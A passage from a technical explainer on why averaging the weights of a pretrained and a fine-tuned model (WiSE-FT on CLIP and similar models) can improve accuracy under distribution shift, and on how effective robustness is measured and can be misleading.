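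f(θ0 + ατ) ≈ f(θ0) + α∇f(θ0)·τ

where ∇f(θ0) holds the rate at which the logits change with each weight. Setting α = 1 shows that ∇f(θ0)·τ ≈ f(θ1) − f(θ0), and putting this back in gives

f((1 − α)θ0 + αθ1) ≈ (1 − α)f(θ0) + αf(θ1)

If a network's logits are exactly linear in its weights, averaging the weights has the same effect as averaging the logits. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is convex in the logits, so the loss of the averaged logits is never higher than the average of the separate losses. There is therefore no loss barrier between two such networks, meaning that the loss along the path between their weights never rises above the straight line connecting their losses.

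The next term of the expansion gives the approximation's error. The averaged model's logits differ from the averaged logits by about −½α(1 − α)τᵀHτ, where H holds the second derivatives of f. This error is largest halfway between the two models and grows with the square of the distance between them. For the earlier network that outputs a × b × x, with x = 1, the halfway model between (1, 1) and (1.1, 1.1) outputs 1.1025, while the average of the two outputs is 1.105. Between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the distance is 20 times as long and the error is 400 times as large, so the halfway model outputs 0 while the average of the two outputs is 1.

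Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022) proposed this explanation in *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, after fine-tuning one copy of the text model GPT-2 Large on positive film reviews and another on negative ones. When they mixed the two copies' weights, the generated text became more positive as the positive model's share grew. They measured the text's perplexity, which is how badly a language model predicts it, with a larger GPT-2 and found no barrier. Adding a multiple of the difference between the two copies' weights to the pretrained model's weights gave almost the same curves as adding that multiple of the difference between their outputs to its outputs, as the Taylor expansion predicts.

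They also compared a smaller GPT-2 with a model of the same design that they had pretrained separately. The two models' weights differed far more than those of a model and its fine-tuned copy, and mixtures of the two failed at basic language tasks. That fits the explanation, but the separately trained models presumably also had their neurons in different orders, so the comparison can't show that the distance between their weights caused the failure. The GPT-2 Large experiment was also an easy case, with 1,000 fine-tuning steps at a very low learning rate.

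Neyshabur and colleagues measured distances between the weights of their networks, and these cast doubt on distance as the whole explanation.

| Data | Two fine-tuned copies | Pretrained and fine-tuned | Two trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 178 | 157 | 822 |
| Photographs | 193 | 165 | 815 |
| Line drawings | 219 | 195 | 777 |
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 237 | 255 |

On the three object datasets, networks trained from scratch were about four times as far apart as fine-tuned ones. On chest X-rays they were only 28% further apart, but they still had a barrier between them and the fine-tuned networks had none. Fine-tuning on X-rays also greatly changed the network's internal signals, whose similarity to the pretrained model's was 0.62 in the first layer and 0.05 in the last (1 means equivalent). If the network had stayed close to linear in its weights because they barely moved,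 its internal signals should have barely changed too.

Frankle and colleagues' experiment raises another difficulty. Their ResNet-20 copies separated after 2,000 steps, with most of the learning still ahead of them, and trained for another 61,000, yet a good straight line still connected them. Small changes are probably sufficient for such a line, but they don't seem to be necessary.

### Features that interpolate layer by layer

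Zhou, Yang and colleagues looked inside the networks for a property that could hold over longer distances. The outputs of a layer are called its features. If f^(ℓ)(θ) stands for the features at layer ℓ, two networks have layerwise linear feature connectivity when, at every layer and for every α between 0 and 1,

f^(ℓ)((1 − α)θa + αθb) ∝ (1 − α)f^(ℓ)(θa) + αf^(ℓ)(θb)

The symbol ∝ means that the two sides point in the same direction but may differ in length. They tested this prediction on several image networks, using pairs that shared their early training and pairs whose neurons they had reordered to match. Whenever a pair had linear mode connectivity, the mixed network's features pointed in almost exactly the predicted direction in nearly all layers, even though the two original networks' features differed clearly from each other. For pairs without linear mode connectivity, the mixed network's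 features were much further from the prediction.

If the property holds at the last layer, the barrier cannot be large. When both networks classify an image correctly, the right class has the highest logit in both, so it also has the highest logit in any weighted average of their outputs. The mixed network can therefore be wrong only where at least one of the original networks is wrong. If each original has an error rate of at most 5%, the mixed network has an error rate of at most 10%.

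Zhou, Yang and colleagues proved that two conditions together produce the property. The first concerns R, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Averaging before applying R must give the same result as averaging after, which is true when a neuron's input has the same sign in both networks. With inputs 2 and 4 both orders give 3, but with 2 and −2 they give 0 and 1. The second condition concerns the weight matrices W and incoming features H of each layer:

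(W_a − W_b)(H_a − H_b) = 0

Multiplying the averaged weights by the averaged features produces cross terms such as W_aH_b, and this condition makes them equivalent to the terms one wants, W_aH_a and W_bH_b. The weights and features may both differ a lot, provided that the difference in weights has no effect on the directions in which the features differ. In connected pairs, both conditions held closely, even though weights and features often differed substantially. This explains how two networks can be far apart and still be joined by a good line, but not why training from a shared start satisfies the conditions.

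In *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to models fine-tuned from one pretrained model on different tasks. Here the features matched in length as well as direction, so the ∝ becomes ≈. The researchers called this stronger property cross-task linearity and found it in small networks trained on rotated digits and on separate groups of CIFAR-100 classes.

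They also varied the length of each training stage for a ResNet-18. With more pretraining, up to 20 epochs, the features of the mixed model came closer to the average. Extra fine-tuning had much less effect. This is hard to explain by distance alone, because longer fine-tuning usually moves the weights further from θ0. In their partial theory, distance still matters, along with the flatness of the loss.

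One of their tests bears directly on the line through the pretrained model. They moved the weights 40% of the way towards the fine-tuned model, then equally far in the opposite direction, and compared the average of the two sets of features with the pretrained model's own:

f^(ℓ)(θ0) ≈ ½f^(ℓ)(θ0 + 0.4τ) + ½f^(ℓ)(θ0 − 0.4τ)

The two sides matched closely in the last five blocks of layers. But the test stops well short of θ1 and uses only data from the fine-tuning task. The features may interpolate less well on unfamiliar inputs, such as sketches for a model fine-tuned on photographs.

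## Measuring robustness separately from accuracy

Interpolation changes both accuracy on the reference distribution and accuracy under shift. A rise in accuracy under shift doesn't always mean that the model is more robust, because most things that make a classifier better at ordinary photographs also make it better at unusual ones. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give the example of a model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% under shift, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate under shift, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. To judge which is more robust, one needs to know what accuracy under shift is normal for models with each reference accuracy.

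### Accuracies that fall on a line

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, including 78 standard models, which were trained only on ImageNet and without any special technique for robustness. When they plotted each model's ImageNet accuracy against its accuracy on a shifted test set, the standard models lay close to a straight line. The line accounted for practically all the variation on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00) and 95% of it on ObjectNet.

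The line is straight only when the axes are rescaled. Taori and colleagues applied the function logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) to each accuracy p, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. (A classifier's raw scores are also called logits, but they are a different quantity.) On this scale, going from 90% to 95% counts for nearly twice as much as going from 50% to 60%, which makes sense because going from 90% to 95% halves the errors.

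In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models and found such lines well beyond ImageNet. They stretched the axes with the probit function Φ⁻¹, which has a similar shape. Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. The linear fit between accuracy on CIFAR-10 and accuracy on a re-collected version of its test set had an r² of 0.995. For satellite images from earlier and later years, the r² was 0.984. On CIFAR-10, changing a network's size, stopping its training early or training it on as little as 1% of the data moved the network along the line but not off it. Even nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the most similar training images, fell on the same line as deep networks.

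Miller and colleagues also describe a simple setting in which the line follows from geometry. There are two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and the inputs of each are normally distributed around yμ with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights w answers with the sign of w·x, and the probit of its accuracy is w·μ/(σ‖w‖). Now let the shift replace μ with aμ + bΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and σ with cσ. Then

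probit(shifted accuracy) = (a/c) × probit(reference accuracy) + (b/(cσ)) × (w·Δ)/‖w‖

With thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed w, so the last term nearly vanishes and every classifier falls on a line of slope a/c. This argument requires w to be independent of the shift. If a model's pretraining data contain information about Δ, w can point partly along Δ, which puts the model above the line.

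### The formula and an example

Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as a model's height above the line:

ρ(f) = Acc_shift(f) − β(Acc_ref(f))

Here β(x) is the accuracy under shift that the baseline predicts for a model with reference accuracy x. (It has nothing to do with the decay β of a moving average.) To fit it, they take only the standard models, apply the logit function to both accuracies and run an ordinary linear regression, which gives a slope m and an intercept k:

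logit(β(x)) = m × logit(x) + k

Each shifted test set needs its own fit. If the test set covers only some of ImageNet's classes, the reference accuracy has to be measured on those same classes.

An invented baseline with m = 1 and k = −1 makes the arithmetic easy. Subtracting 1 from a logit divides the odds of a right answer by e, about 2.72. A model with 76.6% reference accuracy has odds of 3.27 to 1, and dividing these by 2.72 gives 1.20 to 1, or a predicted accuracy of 54.6%. The table applies this baseline to three accuracy pairs from the CLIP experiments in the next section.

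| Model | Reference | Under shift | Baseline prediction | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 73.4 | 54.6 | +18.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 | 69.7 | −1.1 |
| Equal mix of the two | 86.8 | 76.9 | 70.8 | +6.1 |

The mix is the most accurate of the three models under shift, but it has only about a third of the zero-shot model's effective robustness. This is because the mix's expected accuracy under shift is higher, and it exceeds that expectation by less than the zero-shot model exceeds its own.

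A real baseline puts the three models in the same order. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fitted m = 0.9225 and k = −0.4896 for ImageNetV2. Their line gives +5.8 for the zero-shot model, −0.1 for the fine-tuned one and +1.8 for the mix, using accuracy on that test set alone. The numbers are smaller partly because ImageNetV2 is a mild shift.

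By this measure, most of the robustness techniques that Taori and colleagues tested gave little or no benefit under natural shifts. The main exception was training on much more data, but even that didn't help consistently. On ImageNetV2, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes scored +2.1 and several trained on a billion Instagram images scored about +1.5, but one trained on 300 million images from Google scored −0.2.

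### How to raise the score without improving the model

A model with a high ρ isn't necessarily useful. Miller and colleagues point out that replacing some of a model's answers with random guesses lifts it above the line. A model exactly on the invented baseline might have 86.2% reference accuracy and 69.7% accuracy under shift. If it guessed at random among 1,000 classes half the time, those accuracies would fall to about 43.2% and 34.9%. The baseline accuracy under shift for a model with 43.2% reference accuracy is only 21.8%, so the guessing model would have an effective robustness of +13.1.

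Taori and colleagues therefore pair ρ with relative robustness, τ, the change in accuracy under shift that an intervention causes. A useful intervention should have positive ρ and τ. Random guessing has a τ of −34.8 in this example. The equal mix in the table has a τ of +8.3 compared with the fine-tuned model.

Even so, ρ is a poor way to choose between mixes. Suppose a developer keeps both CLIP models and flips a coin for each image to decide which one answers. The expected accuracies are the averages of the two models' accuracies, 81.4% and 71.0%, and ρ is +9.3. That is higher than the weight average's +6.1, although the weight average is more than 5 points more accurate on both kinds of data. Comparing both accuracies directly is enough to show that one model is better than another. Effective robustness has the narrower purpose of checking whether a gain under shift is larger than a gain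 in reference accuracy would usually produce.

### Effective robustness fades during fine-tuning

Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness, ρ, after every epoch of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet to classify CIFAR-10, and networks pretrained on JFT, Google's internal set of 300 million images, to classify ImageNet. Effective robustness rose at first, peaked and then declined. By the end of fine-tuning on ImageNet, it had vanished on ImageNetV2, though some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks trained from random weights never had a significant amount.

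During the decline, accuracy under shift was still rising, but more slowly than the baseline predicts for the same rise in reference accuracy. CLIP's loss, described in the first section, was more serious because its average accuracy under shift fell.

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, a 2025 re-examination, tracked raw accuracy instead. On photographs and clip art from the DomainNet benchmark, accuracy under shift improved early in fine-tuning and then levelled off below accuracy on the fine-tuning domain. Full fine-tuning ended with the highest accuracy under shift (73%) and training only the last layer with the lowest (61%), the reverse of the order that Wortsman and colleagues found for CLIP. Because these are raw accuracies, the advantage of full fine-tuning may simply reflect a better fit to the task.

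In Andreassen and colleagues' experiments, the peak was higher for larger networks and for larger, more varied pretraining data. They also tested a JFT-pretrained network on ImageNet without fine-tuning, by matching the two datasets' classes. The network was about 5 points less accurate on ImageNet than zero-shot CLIP but had as much effective robustness, so training on captions, as CLIP does, is not necessary for that robustness.

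Networks near the peak also correctly classified some images that standard models got wrong. Every standard model misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet test images. The best JFT network classified 10% of these correctly at its peak, and zero-shot CLIP about 8%. Andreassen and colleagues suggested that such models would be useful in ensembles, which work better when their members make different mistakes.

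They tried several ways to preserve effective robustness to the end of fine-tuning, but none worked. One was replay, which mixes pretraining examples into the fine-tuning data. Without replay, a ResNet-18 fine-tuned to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 69% to 39% accuracy on ImageNet, its pretraining task. With replay, it kept 63% accuracy on ImageNet but no more effective robustness than without it. This is evidence against forgetting as the main cause of the lost robustness, at least in that network. Reusing the pretrained last layer made no significant difference either, and varying the difficulty of the examples during training did not produce a model with both high robustness and high accuracy. No one had yet achieved that combination when Wortsman and colleagues tried averaging the weights.

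### A baseline for models with different training data

The baseline describes models trained on ImageNet, which zero-shot CLIP was not. Wortsman and colleagues therefore call ImageNet the "reference distribution" rather than "in-distribution." The mismatch also tends to raise ρ, because a model usually does worse on a reference test that doesn't match its training data, and the baseline then predicts lower accuracy for it under shift.

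In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023), Shi, Carlini and colleagues showed that the choice of reference test set can reverse which models look more robust. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned web photographs, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test set. The YFCC models generally looked more robust when ImageNet was the reference, but the ImageNet models did when the reference was held-out YFCC images.

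Their remedy is to predict accuracy under shift from two reference accuracies, x and y, one for each kind of training data:

logit(β(x, y)) = m₁ × logit(x) + m₂ × logit(y) + k

A plane replaces the line and can fit the data much better. For models trained on ImageNet, LAION (a large public set of captioned web images) or both, r² on ImageNet-R rose from 0.22 to 0.98. The average effective robustness of the LAION models fell from +6.0 to zero.

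Shi and colleagues then scored models they had not used to fit the plane, including some they fine-tuned on ImageNet with and without WiSE-FT. The table shows their results averaged over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

| Pretraining data | Model | ρ, ImageNet reference only | ρ, both references |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Zero-shot (OpenCLIP) | +5.98 | +1.26 |
| YFCC | Fine-tuned | −0.99 | −0.25 |
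| YFCC | WiSE-FT | +3.30 | +1.63 |
| LAION | Zero-shot (OpenCLIP) | +22.59 | +1.30 |
| LAION | Fine-tuned | −1.29 | +2.01 |
| LAION | WiSE-FT | +8.29 | +4.68 |

Most of the zero-shot advantage disappears, while WiSE-FT keeps about half of its smaller advantage and does better than ordinary fine-tuning in both groups. The zero-shot models are ready-made and differ from the ones Shi and colleagues fine-tuned, so the rows do not compare the same models before and after fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues also draw no firm conclusion about WiSE-FT, because it is unclear what training distribution a weight average has.

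The method also requires knowing what every model was trained on, which rules out OpenAI's CLIP because its data is private. And it assumes that the two reference sets resemble each other much more than they resemble the shifted tests. That is doubtful for LAION, which contains many drawings. If the LAION reference set contains them too, the method partly subtracts the ability that ImageNet-Sketch measures. The method can still show whether CLIP-style training produces unusual robustness given its training data, but raw accuracy on sketches is more useful to a developer who wants a classifier that works on them.

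### Whether the shifted tests are new to CLIP

A model trained on web data may be familiar with sketches, which are unusual in ImageNet. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images have near-duplicates in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. Their CLIP model correctly classified up to 69% of the duplicated sketches, but only 35% of those with no close counterpart in the training data.

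Researchers tested whether near-copies of test images in the training data explain CLIP's results. They removed every LAION image that was more similar to a test image than any ImageNet training image was, then retrained CLIP. Accuracy on the corresponding tests fell only slightly, so near-copies were not the main reason for CLIP's success.

A year later, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), by members of the same team, showed that this filter had removed lookalikes of particular test images but left millions of other drawings and paintings. They trained classifiers to tell photographs from renditions and applied them to a deduplicated version of LAION. By a strict count, at least 7.9% of its images were renditions, about 16 million in all, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet. Renditions still made up 6.4% of the filtered set from 2023.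 When they trained CLIP on 57 million natural images only, it did noticeably worse on renditions.

This changes what a high score on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch means. Zero-shot CLIP does well on them largely because its training data included many renditions, so a mix that recovers this accuracy is preserving an ability CLIP already had. That can be useful, but it is weak evidence that the mix will handle inputs unlike anything in either training set. This objection applies less to ObjectNet and ImageNet-A because they consist of photographs, and fine-tuning lowered CLIP's accuracy on both.

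### Shifts without a line

For some shifts, models' accuracies on the original and shifted data don't fall close to a line, so robustness can't be measured as distance from one. Miller and colleagues trained networks to detect tumours in tissue images and tested them on slides from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. They also found a poor linear fit, with an r² of 0.44, when they added plain random noise to CIFAR-10 images. The r² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the images themselves, as their simple theory predicts.

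Spurious features can bend the line or reverse its slope. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes a moon-shaped pattern in place of a line when the data contain spurious correlations. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can make reference accuracy and accuracy under shift negatively correlated. Spurious features are probably part of why fine-tuning harms robustness, so the baseline may be least reliable in some of the cases where developers most need it.

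Checking for a line doesn't require labels for the shifted data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses agreement, the share of images on which two models give the same answer. When accuracies fall on a line, agreement between pairs of neural networks also falls on a line with the same slope and intercept, so unlabelled images are enough to estimate accuracy under shift. Like the baseline, this method is less reliable with spurious correlations, where *Accuracy on the Curve* found that agreement formed its own moon shape, above that of accuracy.

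Measuring robustness depends less on a fitted line when the models being compared have equal reference accuracy. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compared models this way to test whether the structure of a vision model's attention, the mechanism that combines information from different parts of an image, affects the model's robustness. Shifting that structure by up to half the difference between distilled and fine-tuned models did not produce a corresponding change in effective robustness.

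### What an average of five tests hides

ImageNet-A contains only images that ResNet-50 misclassified, so its baseline bends at ResNet-50's accuracy. Less accurate models score close to chance on it. Taori and colleagues found that above that level, each additional point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. They fitted separate lines on either side of the bend, while Shi and colleagues left ImageNet-A out. A single baseline for the average of all five tests, like the invented one above, does not show this bend.

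The average also doesn't show which test sets a gain comes from. With only ImageNet as the reference, the LAION zero-shot models score +22.6, the average of +39.8 on ImageNet-R, +38.9 on ImageNet-Sketch, +6.9 on ObjectNet and +4.7 on ImageNetV2. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the two tests made up of renditions, account for 87% of the total and are the most affected by drawings in the pretraining data. WiSE-FT's +4.7 with both references is just as uneven, with +10.2 on ImageNet-Sketch, +7.4 on ImageNet-R and less than 1 point on each of the other two.

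## Interpolating CLIP with its fine-tuned copy

Andreassen and colleagues tried to preserve robustness by changing how the model is fine-tuned. WiSE-FT, which Wortsman and colleagues introduced in September 2021, instead averages the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models after ordinary fine-tuning. Their averaged CLIP model was more accurate than either of those models on ImageNet and on all five shifted test sets.

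### The two steps

WiSE-FT begins with ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP's image encoder and a last layer on labelled images of the task. The last layer starts out as the zero-shot classifier, the matrix of caption vectors described earlier. Before training, Wortsman and colleagues multiply this matrix by the constant that CLIP learned for scaling its similarities, so no separate scaling is needed. They also rescale every image vector to length 1, as CLIP does. The fine-tuned and zero-shot models therefore compute their logits in the same way and differ only in their weights.

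The last layer's initialization matters because WiSE-FT averages that layer along with all the others. If the layer started with random weights, the average would perform worse, as Lee and Kang's moving averages did.

By default, fine-tuning makes ten passes through the training data. The learning rate rises to 3 × 10⁻⁵ over the first 500 steps and then gradually falls. Random cropping is almost the only data augmentation.

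The averaging takes only a few lines of code in PyTorch, a common library for neural networks:

```
theta_0 = torch.load(zeroshot_file)["state_dict"]
theta_1 = torch.load(finetuned_file)["state_dict"]
mixed = {name: (1 - alpha) * theta_0[name] + alpha * theta_1[name]
         for name in theta_0}
model.load_state_dict(mixed)
```

The first two lines load the saved weights, which PyTorch stores in named blocks. The next statement applies the interpolation formula to each block, and the last line puts the result into the model. The two files must contain the same blocks, so the method can't merge networks of different designs.

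### Results on ImageNet and its five shifts

The table shows percent accuracy for the largest CLIP model, ViT-L/14@336px, with α = 0.5. The last column gives the coin-flip baseline from the previous section, which is the average of the zero-shot and fine-tuned accuracies.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | WiSE-FT | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (reference) | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 | 81.4 |
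| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 | 73.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 79.8 | 89.4 | 84.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 57.9 | 64.7 | 59.4 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 63.3 | 71.1 | 66.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 65.4 | 79.9 | 71.6 |
| Average of the five shifts | 73.4 | 68.6 | 76.9 | 71.0 |

Compared with fine-tuning alone, averaging the weights raises accuracy under distribution shift by 8.3 points and ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points. The largest gain is 14.5 points on ImageNet-A, where fine-tuning had lowered accuracy the most.

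The improvement over the zero-shot model is smaller, averaging 3.5 points under distribution shift. More than half of it comes from ImageNetV2, the test set that closely resembles ImageNet. On the other four sets, average accuracy rises from 74.2% to 76.3%. WiSE-FT therefore mostly preserves abilities CLIP already had on unfamiliar images and adds about two points of accuracy.

Wortsman and colleagues also applied WiSE-FT to a copy of CLIP with only the last layer fine-tuned, where averaging weights is the same as averaging logits. With α = 0.5, this gave 83.7% accuracy on ImageNet and 75.9% under shift, both lower than the end-to-end version. Before averaging, the last-layer model did better under shift, at 72.6% compared with 68.6% for the end-to-end model. A fine-tuned model's own robustness is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will perform once averaged with the pretrained model.

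### The chord and the trade-off curve

The coin can be biased so that the fine-tuned model answers with probability α. As α goes from 0 to 1, the expected accuracies trace a straight line, or chord, between the two models on a plot of ImageNet accuracy against accuracy under distribution shift. A useful way of combining the models has to do better than this chord.

Wortsman and colleagues made two observations about ImageNet and the five shifts. One is that the weight average is at least as accurate as the chord at every α:

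Acc((1 − α)θ0 + αθ1) ≥ (1 − α)Acc(θ0) + αAcc(θ1)

The other observation is that on each test set, some α gives a model at least as accurate as the better of the two originals. This is stronger because a curve could stay above the chord without rising above the chord's higher end.

Both observations are empirical and come from measuring models at steps of 0.05 in α. The table gives some of these measurements for the largest CLIP model.

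| α | ImageNet | Average under shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| 0.05 | 78.7 | 74.6 |
| 0.2 | 83.2 | 76.7 |
| 0.35 | 85.7 | 77.4 |
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |
| 0.6 | 87.1 | 76.0 |
| 0.8 | 86.9 | 73.3 |
| 0.95 | 86.5 | 69.9 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 68.6 |

The trade-off curve bows out from the straight line between the two models, towards higher accuracy on both ImageNet and shifted data. Moving 20% of the way from the zero-shot weights to the fine-tuned ones gives about two-thirds of fine-tuning's gain on ImageNet and raises accuracy under shift by 3.3 points. Moving 5% of the way back from the fine-tuned weights to the zero-shot ones also improves both accuracies.

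Average accuracy under shift peaks at α = 0.35, and ImageNet accuracy first reaches its peak at α = 0.6. There is a real trade-off only between these values, where a developer can exchange 1.4 points of one for 1.4 points of the other. Outside that range, moving α towards it generally improves both accuracies or at least lowers neither.

The best α varies between test sets. It is between 0.2 and 0.3 for ImageNet-R and 0.5 for ImageNetV2, so the fine-tuned model should get more weight on images that resemble its training data. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift.

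The curve for the smaller ViT-B/16 has the same shape. Fine-tuning raises its accuracy on ImageNet from 68.3% to 81.3% but lowers its accuracy under distribution shift from 58.1% to 53.8%. An equal mix of the pretrained and fine-tuned weights scores 81.7% on ImageNet and 63.0% under shift.

### Satellites, wildlife and video

Zero-shot CLIP is strong on ImageNet and its variants, which might be why mixing its weights back in helps. Wortsman and colleagues therefore tested six other shifts, including two where zero-shot CLIP is very weak. In FMoW, the model classifies what a satellite image shows, and the shifted test uses later images and counts only the region with the lowest accuracy. In iWildCam, the model identifies the animal in a photo from a motion-triggered camera, and the shifted test uses cameras in new places. The iWildCam score, macro F1, gives every species equal weight and penalizes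 both missed animals and false identifications. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are re-collections of CIFAR-10, and the last two test sets consist of video frames.

| Shifted test | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, worst region | 23.8 | 46.0 | 49.5 |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.5 | 95.9 | 97.6 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 93.4 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 95.9 | 86.5 | 95.5 |
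| YTBB-Robust | 95.8 | 66.5 | 89.7 |

The most surprising result is on iWildCam, where the zero-shot model scores only 15.5, yet giving it half the weight raises the fine-tuned model's score by 6.2 points. The score on images from the familiar cameras also rises, from 52.1 to 55.8. Evidently, a pretrained model can improve the combined model even when it performs poorly alone.

The exceptions are the two video sets, where the equal mix is far better than the fine-tuned model but worse than the zero-shot model, which leads by 6.1 points on YTBB-Robust. Even the best α beats the zero-shot model by only 0.2 points on YTBB-Robust and 0.6 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer for these two sets, so the results aren't directly comparable with those on the other four.

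### Gains without a shift

The equal mix beat the fine-tuned model on all seven datasets that Wortsman and colleagues tried. This is surprising because fine-tuning aims directly at accuracy on the reference distribution, so one would expect moving back towards θ0 to lower it. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 98.6% to 99.3%, which halves the errors. It rose from 91.6% to 93.3% on car models, from 94.4% to 96.1% on dishes of food and from 81.9% to 84.6% on surface textures. The smallest gain was 0.6 points, on ImageNet.

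Averaging also helps when there is little data for fine-tuning. With 16 labelled images per ImageNet class, the equal mix for ViT-B/16 reached 73.0% with only the last layer trained and 72.4% with all layers trained. CoOp, a method that leaves the network unchanged and learns better wording for the captions, reached 71.7%. In tests with a single image per class, the zero-shot model was better on average than the model with a fine-tuned last layer, and mixes with a small α did well.

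### Models other than CLIP

Like CLIP, Google's ALIGN and BASIC models learned from images with captions. Wortsman and colleagues also tested a ViT-H/14 pretrained on JFT, which learned from class labels instead of captions. They turned it into a zero-shot classifier by matching ImageNet classes to JFT classes. They found matches for 973 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and counted images from the other 27 as errors.

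Each cell gives ImageNet accuracy followed by average accuracy under the five shifts. The last column shows another point on each curve.

| Model | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | α = 0.5 | Another α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | 76.4 / 74.6 | 88.2 / 75.0 | 86.3 / 78.4 | 0.8: 88.0 / 77.1 |
| ViT-H (JFT) | 72.9 / 65.3 | 85.4 / 69.8 | 82.9 / 72.1 | 0.8: 85.2 / 72.0 |
| BASIC-M | 81.4 / 74.5 | 86.2 / 73.2 | 85.6 / 77.3 | 0.75: 86.2 / 76.1 |
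| BASIC-L | 85.6 / 84.1 | 87.5 / 76.3 | 87.9 / 83.4 | 0.2: 87.5 / 85.0 |

All the mixes in the table lie above the chord, but the equal mix lowers ImageNet accuracy by 1.9 points for ALIGN and 2.5 points for the JFT model, compared with fine-tuning alone. Both do better with α = 0.8, which keeps ImageNet accuracy within 0.2 points of the fine-tuned model's and still adds about two points to accuracy under distribution shift.

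BASIC-L has the opposite problem. It is so good before fine-tuning that the equal mix is 0.7 points worse under shift than the original model, and α = 0.2 works better. These alternative values of α come from looking at the test results, which a developer without shifted test data couldn't do.

Averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights raised average accuracy under distribution shift even for ALIGN and the JFT model, where fine-tuning had not lowered it. So the method does more than recover accuracy lost in fine-tuning.

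### Could better fine-tuning do the same?

A lower learning rate can preserve robustness, but it can also reduce accuracy on ImageNet, so it does not replace averaging the weights. The two ViT-B/16 runs described in the first section differed by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 under distribution shift. When Wortsman and colleagues tried a wider range of learning rates, raising the rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ added 5 points on ImageNet and removed 8 under shift. Tuning the learning rate on ImageNet data would therefore tend to select the less robust models.

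No method tested without weight averaging reached the best WiSE-FT curve. The trends were similar when the training images were altered more strongly, such as with flips and color changes. Interpolation also worked on the model fine-tuned with the high learning rate, so a developer can use a high rate and adjust α afterwards.

They also tested a penalty on distance, which adds λ‖θ − θ0‖² to the loss so that the weights stay near their starting values. This sounds much like interpolation, but its models also fell short of the curve. A simplified case shows how the two differ. Suppose that the training loss is a bowl centred on θ1, and that it rises with weight i as ½h_i(θ_i − θ1_i)², where h_i is the steepness. With the penalty added, the minimum for that weight is at

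(1 − α_i)θ0_i + α_iθ1_i, where α_i = h_i/(h_i + 2λ)

The penalty gives each weight its own mixing coefficient. With λ = 1, a weight with a steepness of 18 moves 90% of the way to its fine-tuned value, and one with a steepness of 2 moves 50%. So the penalty mostly keeps the changes to which the training loss is most sensitive, which can include changes that exploit a spurious feature, such as the sea behind a turtle. Interpolation scales back every change by the same proportion. This may partly explain why it is more robust, but the loss of a real network is not a simple bowl, and Wortsman and colleagues did not test the explanation.

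Penalizing changes in the network's outputs may work better than penalizing changes in its weights. In 2026, Morelli and colleagues proposed SAE-FT, which uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each image vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to recognizable concepts, such as a ladder or red paint. During fine-tuning, SAE-FT penalizes the model for using features that the zero-shot model did not use for the same image.

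Morelli and colleagues report that SAE-FT matches or exceeds the best earlier methods on ImageNet and its shifted test sets. If so, weight averaging is no longer the only known way to reach this level of robustness. Weight averaging is still simpler, because SAE-FT requires training the autoencoder first and running the original model alongside the new one throughout fine-tuning.

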